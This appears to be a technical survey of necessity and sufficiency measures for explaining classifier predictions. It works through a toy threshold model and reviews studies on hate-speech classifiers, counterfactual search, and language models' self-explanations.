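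- α = P(*X* = 1 is a cause of the prediction | *X* = 1, *Y* = 1)
- β = P(*Y*(1) = 1)

Here α measures necessity and β measures sufficiency. To find β for *b*, we set *b* to 1 in all eight inputs and count how many end up in class 1. Four do, so β is 1/2. When we do the same for *a*, six end up in class 1, so β is 3/4.

Pearl's PS for *b* is only 1/3 because it leaves out inputs that were already in class 1 or already had *b* = 1. β is the probability that the model predicts class 1 with the feature in place, while PS is the probability that adding the feature changes the prediction. If the model predicts class 1 for nearly every input, β can be high even for a feature the model ignores, but PS for that feature would be 0.

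The value of α depends on what counts as a cause. Halpern's actual cause is broader than the but-for test, because we can change some other features first and then check whether the feature makes a difference. For (1, 1, 1), we can set *c* to 0, and the class then depends on *b*. For (1, 1, 0), the class already depends on *b*. So *b* = 1 is an actual cause in both inputs that count, and its α is 1. Feature *a* also has an α of 1, although its weight in the model is four times that of *b*.

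Mothilal and colleagues therefore also define a version of α that counts only but-for causes. It is the fraction of a feature's possible alternative values that change the prediction when the other features keep their original values. For a binary feature, this is the leave-one-out result, so at (1, 1, 1) it is 1 for *a* and 0 for *b*. For the friend who likes reading, it is 1/2.

They use α and β to explain why popular methods disagree. Counterfactual searches look for changes that alter the prediction, so they are related to the but-for version of α. LIME and SHAP are closer to β because both estimate how far a feature's presence leads to the observed prediction. They interpret LIME's weight for a binary feature as an estimate of the difference in β between the feature's two values. For *b* this difference is 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4, which equals its PNS because the model is monotone.

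### Precision and recall

Watson and colleagues start from a factor, which is any yes-or-no property of an input, such as "*b* = 1" or "income is above $50,000". They use Pearl's abbreviations for different quantities:

- PS = P(the model predicts *y* | the factor is present)
- PN = P(the factor is present | the model predicts *y*)

They compare these to precision and recall, two standard measures of a classifier's accuracy. Imagine predicting the model's output from the factor alone, guessing class 1 whenever *b* = 1. Precision is the fraction of those guesses that are right, and recall is the fraction of class 1 inputs that the guesses find. All we need is a table of counts:

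| | Class 1 | Class 0 |
|---|---|---|
| *b* = 1 | 2 | 2 |
| *b* = 0 | 1 | 3 |

Four inputs have *b* = 1 and two of them are in class 1, so the sufficiency of *b* is 1/2. Three inputs are in class 1 and two of them have *b* = 1, so the necessity of *b* is 2/3. For *a*, the same method gives a sufficiency of 3/4 and a necessity of 1.

These numbers are computed without flipping any values. The input (1, 1, 1) counts as evidence that *b* is necessary, because *b* = 1 and the class is 1. Under Pearl's definition, the same input counts against the necessity of *b*, because the class stays the same without *b*. Here, the only input that counts against it is (1, 0, 1), which has class 1 although *b* = 0.

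The results for both features are:

| Measure | *a* | *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out at (1, 1, 1) | class changes | no change |
| Pearl's PN | 1 | 1/2 |
| Necessity as recall | 1 | 2/3 |
| α with actual causes | 1 | 1 |
| Pearl's PS | 3/4 | 1/3 |
| Sufficiency as precision | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| β | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Pearl's PNS | 3/4 | 1/4 |

*a* is fully necessary under all the definitions. For *b*, the leave-one-out test gives 0 because it uses only one input, where *c* makes up for the loss of *b*. Pearl's PN is 1/2 because it also includes a second input, where *c* does not make up for the loss. Recall is 2/3 because it is the share of class 1 inputs that contain *b*, whether or not they would still be in class 1 without it.

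Recall and precision can both be above 0 for a feature that the model ignores. If we add a fourth feature that the model ignores and that equals 1 in half of the inputs at random, half of the class 1 inputs will contain it, so its necessity will be 1/2. Its sufficiency will be 3/8, the share of all inputs in class 1. A property that every input has, such as containing at least one word, would have a necessity of 1. The necessity of 2/3 and sufficiency of 1/2 for *b* should therefore be compared with 1/2 and 3/8. Pearl's three probabilities are all 0 for a feature that cannot affect the output, as Galhotra and colleagues prove for their versions.

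An advantage of the recall version is that it extends naturally to several explanations at once. Watson and colleagues define the necessity of a set of factors as the probability that at least one of them is present, given the prediction. In the threshold model, "*a* = 1 and *b* = 1" always produces class 1, and so does "*a* = 1 and *c* = 1". Each combination has a sufficiency of 1 and a necessity of 2/3. Together they have a necessity of 1, because there is no other way to reach class 1. A user can see from this number whether a list of explanations is complete. (Their algorithm for finding such lists is called LENS.)

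They also show that SHAP scores are built from sufficiency, because the model's expected output when some features are known equals the precision of keeping those features fixed while the others vary. In the threshold model, revealing *b* first raises this precision from 3/8 to 1/2. Revealing it second, after *a*, raises it from 3/4 to 1, and in every other position *b* adds nothing. The average over the six possible orders is 1/12 for *b* and 11/24 for *a*. The score for *b* doesn't match any of the necessity or sufficiency scores in the table.

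### The choice of reference distribution

Every number so far, apart from the leave-one-out result, relies on the assumption that all eight inputs are equally likely. The inputs over which we average, with their weights, are the reference distribution, and changing it can change the scores without any change to the model. Suppose that *a* and *b* are still 1 half the time, but *c* is 1 more or less often. The scores for *b* are then:

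| How often *c* = 1 | Pearl's PN | Pearl's PS | Necessity as recall | Sufficiency as precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

Since *b* only matters when *c* is 0, it becomes less necessary as *c* = 1 becomes more common. Precision stays at 0.50 because an input with *b* = 1 is in class 1 exactly when *a* = 1, whatever *c* is. The leave-one-out result at (1, 1, 1) doesn't change either.

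Suppose instead that the distribution is restricted to inputs near the original, with equal weights on (1, 1, 1) and the three inputs that differ from it in one feature. Pearl's PS for *a* rises from 3/4 to 1, because the only remaining input with *a* = 0 is (0, 1, 1), and setting *a* to 1 there changes the class. The input where this change fails, (0, 0, 0), is excluded because it differs from the original in all three features. PS for *b* becomes undefined, because none of the four inputs has both *b* = 0 and class 0.

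A claim like "*a* is sufficient" is incomplete without the range of inputs it covers. In the 2022 expansion of their paper, Watson and colleagues illustrate the choice of range with Anne, whose bank has refused her a loan. She can compare herself with one similar applicant who succeeded, with all successful applicants, or with successful applicants of her own age and income. All three comparisons are reasonable, but comparing her with one similar applicant best explains her own case, while comparing all successful and unsuccessful applicants explains the bank's policy.

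The right range is harder to define for text, because a word has no list of alternative values and the rest of the sentence can vary endlessly. Balkır and colleagues use two distributions of altered sentences, one for necessity that stays close to the original and one for sufficiency that is more spread out. This suits the two questions, but the two scores are measured on different sets of sentences, so a necessity of 0.6 and a sufficiency of 0.4 don't by themselves show that a word is more necessary than sufficient.

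An algorithm can also choose the range. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test*, search for the neighborhood of the input in which a feature's PNS is highest and use that maximum as the feature's score. In their example, a model predicts 1 when *x*₁ − *x*₂ is greater than 1 and ignores *x*₃. At the input (1, 1, 1), replacing any combination of features with 0 leaves the prediction at 0, so masking gives the relevant *x*₁ and the irrelevant *x*₃ the same score. In a wider neighborhood, changing *x*₁ sometimes changes the prediction while changing *x*₃ never does, so the maximum PNS can separate them. The drawback is that two features may get their scores from different neighborhoods, and the user no longer decides which inputs the explanation is about.

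### Must necessity be causal?

Galhotra and colleagues argue that explanations of a model's decisions should be causal. They write that existing methods, including LIME and those based on Shapley values, can be "incorrect and misleading" because they capture correlations between input and output. Watson and colleagues quote this criticism of correlation-based methods but misread it as a judgment on all non-causal uses of necessity and sufficiency, and object that it conflicts with many common uses of the terms. The two groups still disagree about how to define the terms.

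Features that are copies of each other, as in Janzing and colleagues' example, provide a strong argument for the causal measures. Suppose the data included a feature *d* that always equals *a* but that the model ignores. Measured as recall and precision, its necessity and sufficiency would be 1 and 3/4, the same as for *a*. Pearl's PN, PS and PNS, calculated by setting *d* and leaving the other features unchanged, would all be 0.

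Even the causal answer depends on whether the intervention can change other features too. LEWIS includes these indirect effects, using a diagram of which features influence which. If *d* were a training course and *a* the skill it teaches, setting *d* to 0 would also set *a* to 0, and LEWIS would give *d* a necessity of 1. Galhotra and colleagues want this result because a model can discriminate on one feature by using another as a substitute. They cite an online shop that set its prices by how far customers lived from competitors' stores. The pricing algorithm never used income, but people who lived further away tended to be poorer.

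This also explains how LEWIS can report fractions for individuals. In a loan example, it gives one successful applicant's credit history a necessity of 53%. Changing only that entry in a deterministic model would give 0% or 100%. LEWIS gets a value in between because it averages over the other changes to the application that might have come with a worse credit history. Leave-one-out masking holds all other features fixed, so it measures only the model's direct response.

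Galhotra and colleagues acknowledge that the diagram can be wrong or missing. Without one, LEWIS assumes that nothing influences both the feature and the decision, and that raising the feature's value never makes the decision less favorable. Its scores then measure a correlation among similar people, which Galhotra and colleagues say has a causal meaning only if those assumptions hold.

Watson and colleagues prefer a framework that allows logical, probabilistic and causal readings, depending on how the user builds the reference distribution. Their main criticism of Pearl's definitions is that these include only one of two possible notions of necessity. In logic, "*x* is necessary for *y*" can mean "if *y*, then *x*" or the equivalent "if not *x*, then not *y*", but the corresponding conditional probabilities can differ. For *b*, P(*b* = 1 | class 1) is 2/3, while P(class 0 | *b* = 0) is 3/4.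 Both are 1 when necessity is perfect, as it is for *a*.

Pearl's PN corresponds to the "if not *x*, then not *y*" version. Watson and colleagues prove that PN is the sufficiency of the negated factor for the other outcome, over a suitable set of counterfactual cases. For *b*, we take the inputs with *b* = 1 and class 1, remove *b*, and measure how often the class becomes 0. This fraction, 1/2, is Pearl's PN. In their view, Pearl therefore has two kinds of sufficiency and nothing that corresponds to recall.

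The criticism is mathematically correct, but it doesn't make recall a better measure of what leave-one-out masking tests. Masking removes a feature to see whether the prediction changes, which is what Pearl's PN averages. Recall is useful for other purposes, such as checking whether a list of explanations covers every way of reaching a prediction. It can also apply to properties that aren't among the model's inputs. For example, an auditor would want to know that 90% of rejected applicants are women when only half of all applicants are, even before anyone has worked out the cause.

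### Sufficient for which outcome?

Papers also differ in which outcome a "sufficient" feature is sufficient for. In the logical literature, including *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (Darwiche and Ji, 2022), a sufficient reason is a minimal part of the input that guarantees the model's decision. The input (1, 1, 1) has two sufficient reasons, "*a* = 1 and *b* = 1" and "*a* = 1 and *c* = 1".

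Amgoud and Cooper use "sufficient reason" for a reason against the decision, meaning values that would lead to a different class if they were present. For (1, 1, 1), "*a* = 0" is a sufficient reason because no input with *a* = 0 is in class 1, and "*b* = 0 and *c* = 0" is another. Their necessary reasons are parts of the input for which every possible replacement changes the class. "*a* = 1" is a necessary reason and "*b* = 1" is not, but "*b* = 1 and *c* = 1" is if we change both values.

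They also distinguish a weaker and a stronger kind of sufficient reason, which they call credulous and sceptical. For (1, 1, 0), changing *b* to 0 leads to class 0, so "*b* = 0" is a credulous sufficient reason. It is not a sceptical one, because (1, 0, 1) has *b* = 0 and is still in class 1. They show that nearly all existing methods for generating counterfactuals produce credulous reasons. A successful flip in a leave-one-out test also produces a credulous reason, since it shows that one change works for one input.

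Chen, Cai and colleagues also use the terms differently. They treat altering a feature as the cause and the changed prediction as the effect, so their PS is high when altering the feature is enough to change the prediction. In most other papers, such a feature would count as necessary.

Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2025) point out in *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* that necessity and sufficiency may not cover everything that matters to a model. At (1, 1, 1), *b* alone is neither necessary nor sufficient in the strict sense, but the model uses it, and at (1, 1, 0) the prediction depends on *b*.

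## What do separate necessity and sufficiency scores reveal?

The threshold model with three binary features has only eight inputs, so we could compute its scores by listing them all. Because real classifiers have far too many inputs to list, researchers have to estimate the scores from a sample of altered inputs, and they often simplify the definitions to save computing time. Published scores therefore depend on the estimator as well as the classifier.

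### Two scores for every word

Balkır and colleagues score all the words of a sentence from one set of altered sentences:

1. Pick a random subset of the words and mask it.
2. Have a language model fill each gap with a new phrase.
3. Run the classifier on the result.
4. Count the outcome towards the necessity of every word that the edit replaced, and towards the sufficiency of every word that it kept.

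A word's necessity is roughly the share of edits replacing it that change the prediction, and its sufficiency is roughly the share of edits keeping it that leave the prediction unchanged. An edit that replaces *k* of a sentence's *n* words has weight 1/*k* in the necessity scores and 1/(*n* − *k*) in the sufficiency scores. These weights divide a changed prediction equally among the replaced words and an unchanged one equally among the kept words. For example, an edit that replaces two words of a six-word sentence has weight 1/2 in the necessity score of each replaced word and 1/4 in the sufficiency score of each kept word.

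Each score requires about 100 edits per word. For 120 test sentences, this came to 66,120 altered sentences, which took about six hours to generate on an ordinary four-core processor.

GPT-2 filled the gaps, after further training on 130,430 posts and comments labelled "neutral". Balkır and colleagues left out hateful posts because a language model trained on them might write something hateful around the word "Muslims". A good classifier would flag the new sentence, and the effect of the added words would be attributed to "Muslims".

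The estimator drops a condition from each definition. Necessity is defined on altered sentences that still contain the word and that the classifier still calls hateful, and it is measured by then changing the word. The estimator changes the word and its neighbors together, without checking whether the classifier would still call the sentence hateful if only the neighbors had changed. Suppose an edit turns "I hate women" into "I love pizza". Changing only "hate" gives "I love women", which is already harmless, so the definition excludes this case. The estimator counts it, at half weight, as evidence that "women" was necessary.

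Measuring sufficiency as defined requires starting with sentences that lack the word and that the classifier calls neutral, then adding the word. The estimator doesn't check what the classifier would predict without the word. That prediction would probably be neutral because the infills are neutral, but if an edit keeps both "hate" and "women", both words get credit for a hateful prediction that "hate" alone might have produced.

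For one of their classifiers, Balkır and colleagues show the scores of two sentences that differ in a single word:

| | These | women / Muslims | disgust | me | so | much |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity, "women" | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Necessity, "Muslims" | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Sufficiency, "women" | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
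| Sufficiency, "Muslims" | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.37 |

"Disgust" is necessary for the classifier to call the first sentence hateful, but hardly necessary in the second, where "Muslims" is enough. Necessity scores of about 0.5 for "me", "so" and "much" look too high for words that add so little. The dropped condition could explain these scores, since the words get partial credit whenever an edit also replaces "women" or "disgust". But they should then also get partial credit in the sentence about Muslims, where they score almost nothing.

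### Biases that a single score can hide

Balkır and colleagues trained six BERT classifiers, two on each of three collections of social media posts. One of each pair detected hate speech and the other detected abuse in general, which need not target a protected group. They then explained the classifiers' predictions on 120 sentences that were openly hateful towards women or Muslims. These came from HateCheck, a set of short template sentences designed to expose the weaknesses of hate speech detectors. For each classifier, they averaged the scores of "women" and "Muslims" over the sentences it classified correctly.

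They then compared these averages with the classifiers' mistakes on other sentences. High sufficiency for a group's name should go with wrongly flagging harmless sentences that mention the group, such as "We are a group of women" or "Muslims are great". There were 45 of these for each group. The classifiers in the table have the names of their training collections, and "false positives" are the harmless sentences that they flagged:

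| Classifier | "women": sufficiency | SHAP | False positives | "Muslims": sufficiency | SHAP | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | 0.29 | 0.36 | 2% | 0.81 | 0.84 | 78% |
| Founta, abuse | 0.34 | −0.07 | 2% | 0.82 | 0.39 | 78% |
| Davidson, hate | 0.21 | 0.01 | 2% | 0.74 | 0.89 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse | 0.43 | 0.42 | 31% | 0.41 | 0.37 | 22% |
| Vidgen, hate | 0.71 | 0.89 | 36% | 0.88 | 0.95 | 82% |
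| Vidgen, abuse | 0.64 | 0.66 | 42% | 0.88 | 0.75 | 96% |

The Founta hate classifier flagged 35 of the 45 harmless sentences about Muslims and only one of the 45 about women. Its sufficiency scores, 0.81 for "Muslims" and 0.29 for "women", reflect that bias.

The best case for separate scores comes from comparing the Founta and Davidson abuse classifiers. SHAP gives "Muslims" nearly the same score in both, 0.39 and 0.37. But the word's sufficiency is 0.82 in the Founta classifier and 0.41 in the Davidson classifier, and the Founta classifier flagged more than three times as many harmless sentences about Muslims. In the Davidson classifier, the word is more necessary (0.83) than sufficient. LIME has a similar problem with "women", which it scores 0.011 in the Founta abuse classifier and 0.012 in the Vidgen hate classifier, although the Founta classifier rarely flags harmless mentions of women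 and the Vidgen classifier often does. SHAP does separate those two, with scores of −0.07 and 0.89.

Such pairs are easy to pick out after the fact, so it's fairer to use all twelve combinations of classifier and group. In the published averages, the rank correlation with the false positive rate is 0.98 for sufficiency, 0.79 for SHAP, 0.60 for LIME and 0.51 for necessity. A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated, so sufficiency tracks this bias almost perfectly and SHAP tracks it reasonably well.

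Part of that success comes from how closely the estimator imitates the HateCheck test. It keeps the word "Muslims", fills the rest of the sentence with neutral text and records how often the classifier still predicts hate. HateCheck measures the false positives in almost the same way, by running the classifier on harmless sentences about Muslims. Balkır and colleagues ran SHAP and LIME with their default settings, which don't imitate the test. The result is still useful to an auditor, who could find the bias by examining a few correctly flagged posts before anyone has written harmless test sentences.

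The evidence for the necessity scores is weaker. A classifier with low necessity should be more likely to flag hostile sentences that target no protected group. The Founta abuse classifier had the lowest average necessity, 0.54 for "women" and 0.65 for "Muslims". It flagged 72% of attacks on individuals, 45% of attacks on groups such as artists or capitalists, and 37% of complaints about objects. The Vidgen hate classifier, with necessity scores of 0.96 and 0.97, flagged 0%, 2% and 0%. But HateCheck labels "You make me sick" as non-hateful, and a classifier trained to detect abuse is right to flag it. Flagging is clearly a mistake for both kinds of classifier only in the complaints about objects, such as "I really can't stand cauliflower". The Davidson hate classifier flagged just 2% of those, even though its necessity for "women" was only 0.58.

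Another prediction about necessity held up better. Hate speech, unlike abuse, has to target a group, so a group's name should be more necessary in a hate classifier than in an abuse classifier trained on the same posts. This was true in five of six comparisons.

The size of a necessity score also depends on what replaces the masked words. When Balkır and colleagues used BERT's mask token instead of new phrases, necessity fell in all twelve combinations, in one case from 0.54 to 0.19. Sufficiency never changed by more than 0.01. Necessity scores from the two methods therefore can't be compared with each other, although the classifiers' order stayed much the same.

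All the results come from a single run on short template sentences about two groups. The six classifiers share one design with 110 million parameters, which is small by current standards.

### Searching for counterfactuals in tables

Mothilal and colleagues instead asked whether the features that LIME and SHAP rank highest are necessary or sufficient. They used three tabular datasets, with a separate neural network for each. The networks predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000 (Adult-Income, 8 features), whether a borrower will repay (LendingClub, 8 features) and whether an applicant is a good credit risk (German-Credit, 20 features).

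They didn't try out random replacements. They used programs that search for valid counterfactuals, meaning altered inputs that get a different prediction, and they restricted which features the programs could change. One program, based on a method by Wachter and colleagues, looks for a counterfactual close to the original input. The other, DiCE, looks for several at once and favors sets that differ from one another. The scores are:

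- necessity = share of the requested counterfactuals that the program finds by changing only the feature
- sufficiency = share that it finds when every feature may change, minus the share that it finds when the feature must keep its value

If a feature is sufficient, the second search in the sufficiency formula should fail and the score should be high. Mothilal and colleagues requested one to eight counterfactuals for each of 200 test cases per dataset and counted only unique ones.

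The features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest scored low on both necessity and sufficiency. In German-Credit, none of the top three had a necessity above 50%, and many were below 30%. Changing the features outside the top three changed the prediction almost every time. In both Adult-Income and German-Credit, the top features' sufficiency was close to zero, because the programs found just as many counterfactuals with a top feature fixed as without that restriction.

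LendingClub was a partial exception. The company assigns each loan one of seven grades, and LIME ranked the grade first for 98% of the test cases. Changing LIME's top feature was almost always enough to produce one counterfactual, but no feature's sufficiency reached 20% when DiCE searched for counterfactuals.

The rankings had some value, since necessity mostly fell from the first feature to the third. But in German-Credit, an applicant who assumed that changing the top feature would reverse the decision would usually have been wrong.

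### How much is due to the search and the metric?

The threshold model helps to separate the behaviour of the metric from that of the classifier. At the input (1, 1, 1), which is in class 1, feature *a* has a but-for necessity of 1 and a sufficiency, β, of 3/4, as calculated earlier. A perfect search program would give these scores instead:

| Counterfactuals requested | Necessity of *a* | Sufficiency of *a* |
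|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.50 |

A binary feature has only one other value, so changing it alone can supply only one counterfactual, however many we request. The loan grade in LendingClub has six other values, so its necessity can't exceed 75% when the program has to find eight counterfactuals. The fall in necessity that Mothilal and colleagues report for larger requests is therefore partly due to the limited number of values each feature can take. This limit doesn't matter when they request a single counterfactual, so the low necessity in German-Credit is most informative in that case.

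The zero in the first row is more serious. With *a* fixed at 1, the program can still find (1, 0, 0), which is in class 0. That single exception reduces the score to zero, even though *a* = 1 preserves the prediction in three cases out of four. With 7 or 19 other features to change, a search program will nearly always find an exception. Near-zero sufficiency in these datasets therefore rules out features that guarantee a prediction, but many of the features could still preserve it most of the time.

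The comparison with the remaining features is also uneven because, in German-Credit, it compares one feature with the 17 outside the top three. Those 17 features together can very likely change a prediction.

The scores also depend on which program generates the counterfactuals. The Wachter method gets several counterfactuals by restarting from random points, and it often finds the same one twice. In LendingClub, this poor search produced few unique counterfactuals with the top feature fixed, which raised that feature's measured sufficiency. A failed search can also lower measured necessity, because a feature will appear unnecessary if the program misses the value that would have changed the prediction.

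Mothilal and colleagues also turned counterfactuals into attribution scores by counting how often each feature changed in them. In German-Credit, DiCE most often changed the number of existing credits and the number of people the applicant supports, which LIME had ranked 13th and 18th of 20 features. These two features ranked highest under DiCE in 98% of the test cases. Such uniformity across different applicants probably means that DiCE's search favors those columns.

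Some settings in LIME and SHAP can widen the gap. Mothilal and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts 1 when 0.45*x*₁ + 0.1*x*₂ is at least 0.5, where both features lie between 0 and 1. At the input (1, 1), lowering *x*₁ to 0.88 changes the prediction, and so does lowering *x*₂ to 0.49, so both are but-for causes. SHAP gives *x*₁ all the credit if it replaces missing features with their medians. If it draws the replacements from the training data, *x*₁ scores 0.69 and *x*₂ scores 0.28. The main experiments used medians to save time. Pawar, Beder and colleagues (2024) likewise found in *On the Impact of Neighbourhood Sampling to Satisfy Sufficiency and Necessity Criteria* that the choice of neighborhood around an input affects how well explanation methods' rankings match the two properties.

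Disagreement was greatest in the largest dataset, where a network used 222 features to predict whether emergency patients would be admitted to hospital. LIME's and SHAP's scores had almost no correlation with each other. Changing LIME's third-ranked feature produced nearly twice as many counterfactuals as changing its first or second, largely because the triage nurse's severity rating ranked third in about 26% of cases. An analyst would conclude from DiCE that the network relied mostly on triage measurements, and from LIME that it relied on the patients' complaints. Only SHAP would lead the analyst to conclude that it relied on demographic details, which would immediately suggest a fairness problem.

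Chowdhury, Mustafa and colleagues (2025), in *A unified framework for evaluating robustness of Machine Learning Interpretability*, measure necessity and sufficiency without the search programs. For necessity, they vary one feature in small steps and count how often the class changes. For sufficiency, they copy the feature's value from a reference case into cases of the other class and count how many switch class. This sufficiency score is close to Pearl's PS, and a single exception can't reduce it to zero. They applied both measures to four simple classifiers that predict whether a drilling site contains oil or gas, with 101 test cases. They still found that a feature LIME or SHAP ranked higher was sometimes less necessary or less sufficient than one ranked lower, so the mismatch doesn't come only from the search programs.

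They treat such cases as a weakness in the explanation because they think a robust ranking should follow both necessity and sufficiency. That seems too strict. In "I hate women", a good detector should treat "women" as fairly necessary but barely sufficient, so no single ranking can follow both properties. Mothilal and colleagues conclude, more modestly, that the methods measure different things and that people should use more than one.

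### A two-stage test

The method of Chen, Cai and colleagues, called FANS, keeps the conditions that Balkır and colleagues dropped. It first collects inputs that meet the condition and only then changes the feature. As noted above, FANS treats *altering* a feature as the cause and a changed prediction as the effect, which affects what its PS and PN mean. For a patch of an image, the test works as follows:

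| | Stage 1: collect inputs | Stage 2: intervene on them |
|---|---|---|
| PS | They resemble the original outside the patch, and their predictions stay the same when FANS alters everything outside it | Alter the patch instead, and count how often the prediction changes |
| PN | They resemble the original inside the patch, and their predictions change when FANS alters it | Alter everything else instead, and count how often the prediction stays the same |

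FANS alters a region by setting each feature in it to a neutral value with probability 1/2. Few real images will meet the conditions in the first stage exactly, so FANS weights every available image by how nearly it meets them, then draws a new sample in proportion to the weights, a standard technique called sampling-importance-resampling. Finally, it combines PS and PN into a single PNS score using the equation that links Pearl's three probabilities. *Beyond Sufficiency* uses similar conditions for time series, measuring the necessity of a set of segments only where those segments alone preserve the prediction.

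Chen, Cai and colleagues use an example about fire to argue for combining the two scores. Fuel, oxygen and heat are together sufficient for burning, and they remain so if we add the irrelevant fact that the ice cream has sold out, so we can't detect the addition from a sufficiency score alone. Oxygen is necessary for burning whether or not we also list fuel and heat, so we can't detect their omission from a necessity score alone. This is a good reason to combine the scores when choosing a set of features. When we are diagnosing a classifier, however, combining them discards the distinction that separated the two abuse classifiers.

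They tested FANS on 4,000 images from each of three collections and on three networks of linked items, such as scientific papers that cite each other. On images, they compared it with ten other methods, including LIME and Zeiler and Fergus's moving grey square. Infidelity measures the mismatch between the attribution scores and the actual changes in output when the input changes. For handwritten digits, it was 900 for FANS, 1,700 for the next best methods and 660,000 for LIME. Other margins were small. When the experimenters removed the highest-scoring features step by step, FANS scored 63.6 on a collection of small photographs and the runner-up scored 63.5.

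In the citation network Citeseer, removing the features that FANS selected changed 76% of predictions, compared with 52% for the best other method, and keeping only those features changed none. But in an artificial network where the right explanation is known, two other methods recovered more of it than FANS did.

An ablation gives the clearest evidence that the two halves of FANS have different effects. Without the PS half, the selected features were much worse at preserving predictions by themselves, but removing them had nearly the same effect as before. Without the PN half, the selected features still preserved predictions, but removing them changed far fewer predictions, so FANS needed both halves to do well on both tests.

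Two simplifications make the computed scores less exact than their definition. The scores are defined over the neighborhood with the highest PNS, but the program sets the neighborhood's size by a rule of thumb, which Chen, Cai and colleagues name as their main limitation. The program also adjusts a mask over all the features at once, so the benchmark results apply to sets of features and do not directly test single-feature scores.

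### Language models as classifiers

Since 2025, several papers have applied the terms "necessity" and "sufficiency" to newer models, though not always with the same meaning. *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (2025) applies them to the reasons a language model gives for its verdict on whether a text is toxic. One toxic element is sufficient for calling a text toxic, and the absence of all such elements is necessary for calling it non-toxic. The paper tests the logic of the model's argument without masking anything.

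*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) measures the sufficiency of a highlighted passage by how much a model's confidence changes when the rest of the text is removed. High sufficiency did not mean that a model could easily identify the passage or that learning from it improved accuracy. The score instead reflected the influence of the surrounding text, so a low score can mean that the rest of the text contained useful evidence, even if the passage itself was informative.

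The closest modern counterpart to the earlier experiments is *Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026), a study from the bank BNY. The study estimated both scores for Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and GPT-5.4 at four levels of reasoning effort. In one task, the models rated the risk of prompts from 1 to 5, with each prompt containing three or four risky passages, such as profanity or a request for illegal advice. In the other, the models chose one of 13 financial advisors for a client described by 18 features. Each task had 100 invented inputs.

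To measure necessity, the experimenters deleted one risky passage, or changed one client feature to a very different value, and checked whether the answer changed. To measure sufficiency, they kept one risky passage and deleted the others, or kept one client feature and replaced the other 17 with "unknown", and checked whether the answer stayed the same. The models had also named the three features that influenced them most. Among those three, the rank correlation between necessity and sufficiency ranged from 0.18 to 0.35 across the models when they chose advisors, and from 0.38 to 0.87 when they rated prompts. So for these models too, the most necessary feature is often not the most sufficient one.

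The study's main purpose was to check the models' own explanations. In 58% of advisor choices, at least one feature the model hadn't named was more necessary than the weakest of the three it had named. The figure for sufficiency was also 58%. For risk ratings, the figures were 26% for necessity and 9% for sufficiency. The advisor figures are less bad than they sound, because each client had 18 features. The test compared the strongest of 15 unnamed features with the weakest of three named ones, so even a fairly good explanation would often fail. A risky prompt had at most four passages, so there were few the model could leave out.

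More reasoning helped the models name sufficient features. When GPT-5.4 chose advisors, the share of its answers that left out a more sufficient feature fell from 76% without reasoning to 40% at the highest reasoning setting. Its ranking of the features it named did not improve as steadily.

As with BERT, the choice of replacement had a large effect on necessity. In a separate check on two Claude models, replacing the top-ranked risky passage changed the rating 71% of the time when the new passage came from a contrasting category, and 31% of the time when it came from the same category. The sufficiency test for ratings is also strict. A fall from 5 to 4 counts as failure, so a passage can score zero even if it accounts for most of the risk.

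Each score for an individual input comes from one altered input, which the experimenters submitted three times. They used the setting that makes a model's answers least random, so the three answers mostly repeat one test and provide little evidence about other replacements. Chen, Liang and colleagues showed the danger of such small samples in a related problem, estimating PNS for whole regions of inputs. When they sampled one input inside the region and one outside it, even wrong regions could get high scores, and the errors shrank only as the samples grew. Averages over 100 inputs are more reliable than the individual scores, but Pawar and colleagues use the individual scores to count overlooked features.

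This experiment did not include LIME or SHAP scores, so it can't show whether separate necessity and sufficiency scores expose biases in large language models that a single attribution score would miss. The direct evidence for that advantage still comes from the experiment with six BERT classifiers.

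## What should take the place of a removed feature?

A leave-one-out score compares a model's predictions with and without a feature, but most classifiers can't run with a feature missing. A model that reads 20 columns needs a value in all 20, and an image classifier needs a value for every pixel. The experimenter has to choose a replacement value, and that choice can reverse the sign of the score.

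Suppose a credit model adds 0.1 to the log-odds of approval for every $1,000 of income, and an applicant earns $30,000. If we replace her income with zero, the log-odds fall by 3, so her income appears to support approval. If we replace it with the average income of $40,000, the log-odds rise by 1, so her income appears to count against her. In an additive model where the feature has weight *w*, the score is *w*(*x* − *r*), where *x* is the original value and *r* is the replacement. Both scores are correct, but the first compares her with someone with no income and the second with someone with an average income.

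A feature therefore scores zero whenever its value already equals the replacement. For example, covering part of a brain scan in black has no effect where the scan is already black, even if the classifier relies heavily on that dark area.

### The options

| Replacement | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing (delete the word) | What if the text were one word shorter? |
| Zero, black or a padding token | What if the slot were blank? |
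| An unknown-word or mask token | What if an unreadable word stood here? |
| The mean or median | What if this feature were typical? |
| Blur, noise or shuffled pixels | What if the details here were gone? |
| A draw from the whole dataset (marginal) | What if this value came from a random other case? |
| A draw from cases that match on the other features (conditional) | What would we expect if we knew only the other features? |
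| An average over a language model's suggestions | What if another plausible word stood here? |
| Generated text that fits another class | Could different content here change the class? |
| The worst possible value | Can any value here change the class? |

Deletion only works for models that accept inputs of any length, and it moves every later word up by one position. In models like BERT, experimenters can instead use attention masking, which stops the other words from drawing on the removed one. The remaining words then keep their original positions, as Hase, Xie and Bansal note in the supplement to their 2021 paper.

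For tables, the main choice is between marginal and conditional draws. If *v* stands for a possible value of feature *i*, the average output without the feature is

marginal: Σ *p*(*v*) *f*(*v*, *x*₋ᵢ)

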